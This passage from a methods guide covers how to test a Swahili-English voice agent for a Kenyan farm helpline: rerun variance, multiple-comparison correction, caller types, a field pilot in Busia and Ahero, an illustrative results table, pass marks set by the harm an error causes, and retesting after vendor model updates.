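An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between speakers directly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple version assumes the same level of variation for every group, which is only an approximation if the levels differ. They probably do differ between speakers, so resampling is the safer default.

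### Reruns and false alarms

In *EVA-Bench*, 53–100% of the variation in automatically calculated scores came from rerunning the same scenario, and 0–47% from differences between scenarios.

Rerunning the same recordings reduces only the variation between runs. Suppose that variation accounts for three-quarters of the variance, and differences between requests and speakers account for the rest. Running every recording three times halves the variance of the average (0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5), while using three times as many independent recordings cuts it to a third. New recordings therefore reduce the variance more per call, but reruns require no extra fieldwork. A reasonable compromise is to run most recordings once and rerun the baseline and the worst case.

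If none of the difficulties had any effect and the 14 comparisons against the baseline were independent, there would still be a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction, which *EVA-Bench* and *τ-Voice* both use, keeps this chance to at most 5%. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 5%/14, the second with 5%/13 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison, so a user can't leave out the ones that weren't significant.

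Passing the strictest limit takes about 80% more calls, so it is worth naming two or three main comparisons in advance. The correction also suits claims about causes better than decisions about safety, because a farmer may lose her crop if the test misses a problem with wrong doses, whereas a false alarm means the team has to retest.

### Who makes the calls

| Caller | Main cost | What it can show | What it misses |
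|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded clips | Making the recordings once | The effect of one change on exactly the same speech | How people react to the agent |
| Simulated caller | Computing, per call | Whole conversations, repeated thousands of times | Real accents, impatience and confusion |
| Recruited caller | Travel, pay and staff time | Real voices and phones on known tasks | People's own problems and reasons to give up |
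| Live pilot | Staff to check calls and fix mistakes | What callers ask, where they call from, when they hang up | Which difficulty caused a failure |

Clips are cheap to score. MsingiAI, a Kenyan company, charges 1.90 Kenyan shillings a minute to transcribe recordings in Swahili and English, so 300 ten-second clips would cost 95 shillings, less than a dollar. Some Swahili phone speech is already available. For example, *IARPA Babel Swahili Language Pack IARPA-babel202b-v1.0d* (Andresen, Bills and colleagues, 2017) contains conversations recorded at 8,000 samples a second. Such recordings can help the team compare recognisers, but it still has to record its own farm requests.

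A test with only one recorded clip has no reply to play when the agent asks "How many millilitres?" The farm line's speakers should therefore also record replies to likely questions, including a repeat, a correction and the dose said digit by digit. Software can then play the reply that fits each question. This allows a whole conversation in a real voice, and these recordings would be the best source for the main matrix.

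Simulated callers are useful for finding faults in the agent before any farmer uses it, but they also make mistakes. *EVA-Bench* regenerated 12% of its calls, nearly always because the caller had strayed from its instructions, while Meyer and colleagues excluded such calls. Either approach can bias the results if the caller makes more mistakes in difficult conditions, so the report should give the number of replaced or excluded calls for each condition.

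Thirty recruits are enough for the matrix above, but not for comparing women with men or one dialect with another. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), on farm-advice projects in Kenya and Bihar, India, describes a much larger user study, with over 800 farmers, 38% of them women.

### A week in Busia and Ahero

MsingiAI's pilot is the closest published example to the imagined farm line. *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (yam News, 2026) summarises the company's record, published on 14 September 2026, of a one-week field trial in the Kenyan towns of Busia and Ahero. Farmers who work with the tractor-hire company Hello Tractor used ordinary phones to call Nia, a voice agent built as a cascade. They could speak Swahili and switch to English, and they needed airtime but no mobile data.

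The trial had problems with background noise and occasional hallucinations, and the company's later improvements included having the agent ask about things it hadn't heard clearly. The trial shows that farmers can reach such an agent by ordinary phone, but the summary gives no call counts or completion rates, so it's unclear how often the agent helps them.

A laboratory score wouldn't have settled that question. The same article describes a Swahili recogniser by Hillary Mutisya and John Mugane that had a WER of only 3.24%, but this was on 1,000 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers mostly reading sentences aloud.

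The farm line's team could learn more from a similar week by deciding beforehand what to record. For each call, it would log the estimated noise, the phone if known, the language mix, requests to repeat, hang-ups and the saved values. Staff would check every dose before the service acted on it and call back some of the callers who gave up. With 100 calls and a 70% completion rate, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, or more if some farmers called several times.

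That is too imprecise for a final conclusion. But even a small pilot shows which combinations are common and how similar one speaker's results are to each other, and the team needs to know both to design the matrix. It makes sense to run a short pilot first, then the controlled test, then a longer pilot.

### A sample results table

These invented results cover eight of the farm line's 16 runs, each with 300 calls. The intervals account for calls being grouped by speaker. "Wrong dose" is the share of calls in which the service saved a wrong dose at any point.

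| Condition | Completion | Change from baseline (95% interval) | Wrong dose | Ask-repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | – | 2% | 6% |
| Baseline again | 79% | −1 (−7 to +5) | 2% | 6% |
| Noise at 0–5 dB | 68% | −12 (−19 to −5) | 5% | 15% |
| Old feature phone | 74% | −6 (−13 to +1) | 3% | 9% |
| 10% packet loss | 72% | −8 (−15 to −1) | 4% | 12% |
| Swahili with English | 71% | −9 (−16 to −2) | 5% | 10% |
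| Likely combination: mixed speech, new feature phone, 5–10 dB | 62% | −18 (−26 to −10) | 7% | 19% |
| Worst case: the four single changes together | 38% | −42 (−51 to −33) | 11% | 31% |

The losses from the four single changes add up to 35 points, and the worst case lost 42. The extra seven points could be chance, because 35 is inside the interval for the worst case, so we can't conclude that the difficulties make each other worse. The old phone may also have no effect, or it may cause a loss of 13 points.

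The full report should add the results for the worst-served speakers and the number of excluded calls. It should also name the exact version of every component so that others can repeat the test.

### Pass marks based on harm

*EVA-Bench* uses the same pass marks for every task. For example, an agent passes on speech if it scores at least 0.95 for saying names, codes and amounts correctly. That works for comparing products, but a farm helpline should have different limits for misspelt names and wrong doses.

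One way to set the limits is to decide how much loss per call the service can tolerate from each kind of error:

highest acceptable error rate = tolerable loss per call / loss from one error

Suppose the team accepts an average loss of ten US cents per call from each kind of error. The last column shows how many calls in a row without that error the team would need to be 95% confident that its rate is below the limit, assuming calls are independent.

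| Error | Loss from one error | Highest acceptable rate | Error-free calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name | $0.50 | 20% | 14 |
| Tractor booked for the wrong day | $10 | 1% | About 300 |
| Wrong dose that damages a crop | $100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The invented service saves a wrong dose in 2% of baseline calls, 20 times the 0.1% limit, so it fails without any pump noise. Even 300 calls without a wrong dose couldn't show that it meets the limit. For errors this serious, the team has to change the service as well as test it, for example by taking doses on the keypad and rejecting any amount above the product's maximum. The team shouldn't weigh the risk of poisoning someone against other outcomes, and a person should check any dose that could do so.

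Completion needs a separate pass mark because a call that ends without a result usually does less harm than one that ends with a wrong result. A fair minimum is the service callers get now. If the existing advice line answers 65% of calls because it is busy for the rest, the agent should complete more than 65% in the common conditions. In the worst case, the team might accept 38% completion as long as the agent detects that it can't hear the caller and transfers the call, but the 11% of calls with a wrong dose would still fail.

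The team should fix these marks before the test and apply them to each common condition. It should also judge each result by the unfavourable end of the interval, so that a small test can't pass simply because it is imprecise.

### When a vendor updates the model

A test result applies only to the version tested, and versions change quickly. In the VAmoS Energy test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Live completed 25.6% of calls and Gemini 3.8 Live completed 40.1%. TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron expands speech recognition platform to 57 languages* (March 2026) reported on Sahara v2, which included a recogniser for mixed Swahili and English. The next release, v2.5, extended mixed-language recognition to 12 African languages, according to IT-Online. Version 2.5 also made fewer errors than v2 on the Swahili AfriSwitch recordings. Without retesting, a team would miss such improvements, as well as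 any update that makes the service worse for one group of callers.

Ivry and colleagues recommend rerunning the same cases after any change, along with cases that the developers haven't used, and checking that tasks which used to succeed still do. For the farm line, that could become the following rule:

1. **Watch for silent changes.** Every week, the team runs the same 50 baseline recordings. If six results get worse and none gets better, it investigates, because chance alone would push all six in that direction only one time in 64.
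2. **Run a short retest after any update.** The old and new versions both handle the baseline, the most common combination and the worst case, using the original recordings and at least 50 new ones.
3. **Hold the update if it does harm.** The old version stays in service if the new one saves more wrong doses, misses a pass mark or clearly serves one group of callers worse.
4. **Repeat the full test after a large change.** A new recogniser, a new speech-to-speech model or an unexplained result in the short retest means running all 15 conditions again.

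Changes to the prompt, the turn-detection settings or the phone provider should count as updates too. Some services change the model without changing its name, so the team should ask vendors for fixed version numbers and keep the old version available.

The recordings also go out of date. Lilian Wanzare, a researcher at Maseno University, told IEEE Spectrum that the vocabulary of Sheng, a Swahili-based urban slang, keeps changing, according to yam News. New pesticides and tractor services add new names too. Replacing a fifth of the requests each year with ones from recent calls would keep the test close to what farmers say and leave enough old recordings to compare results from year to year.
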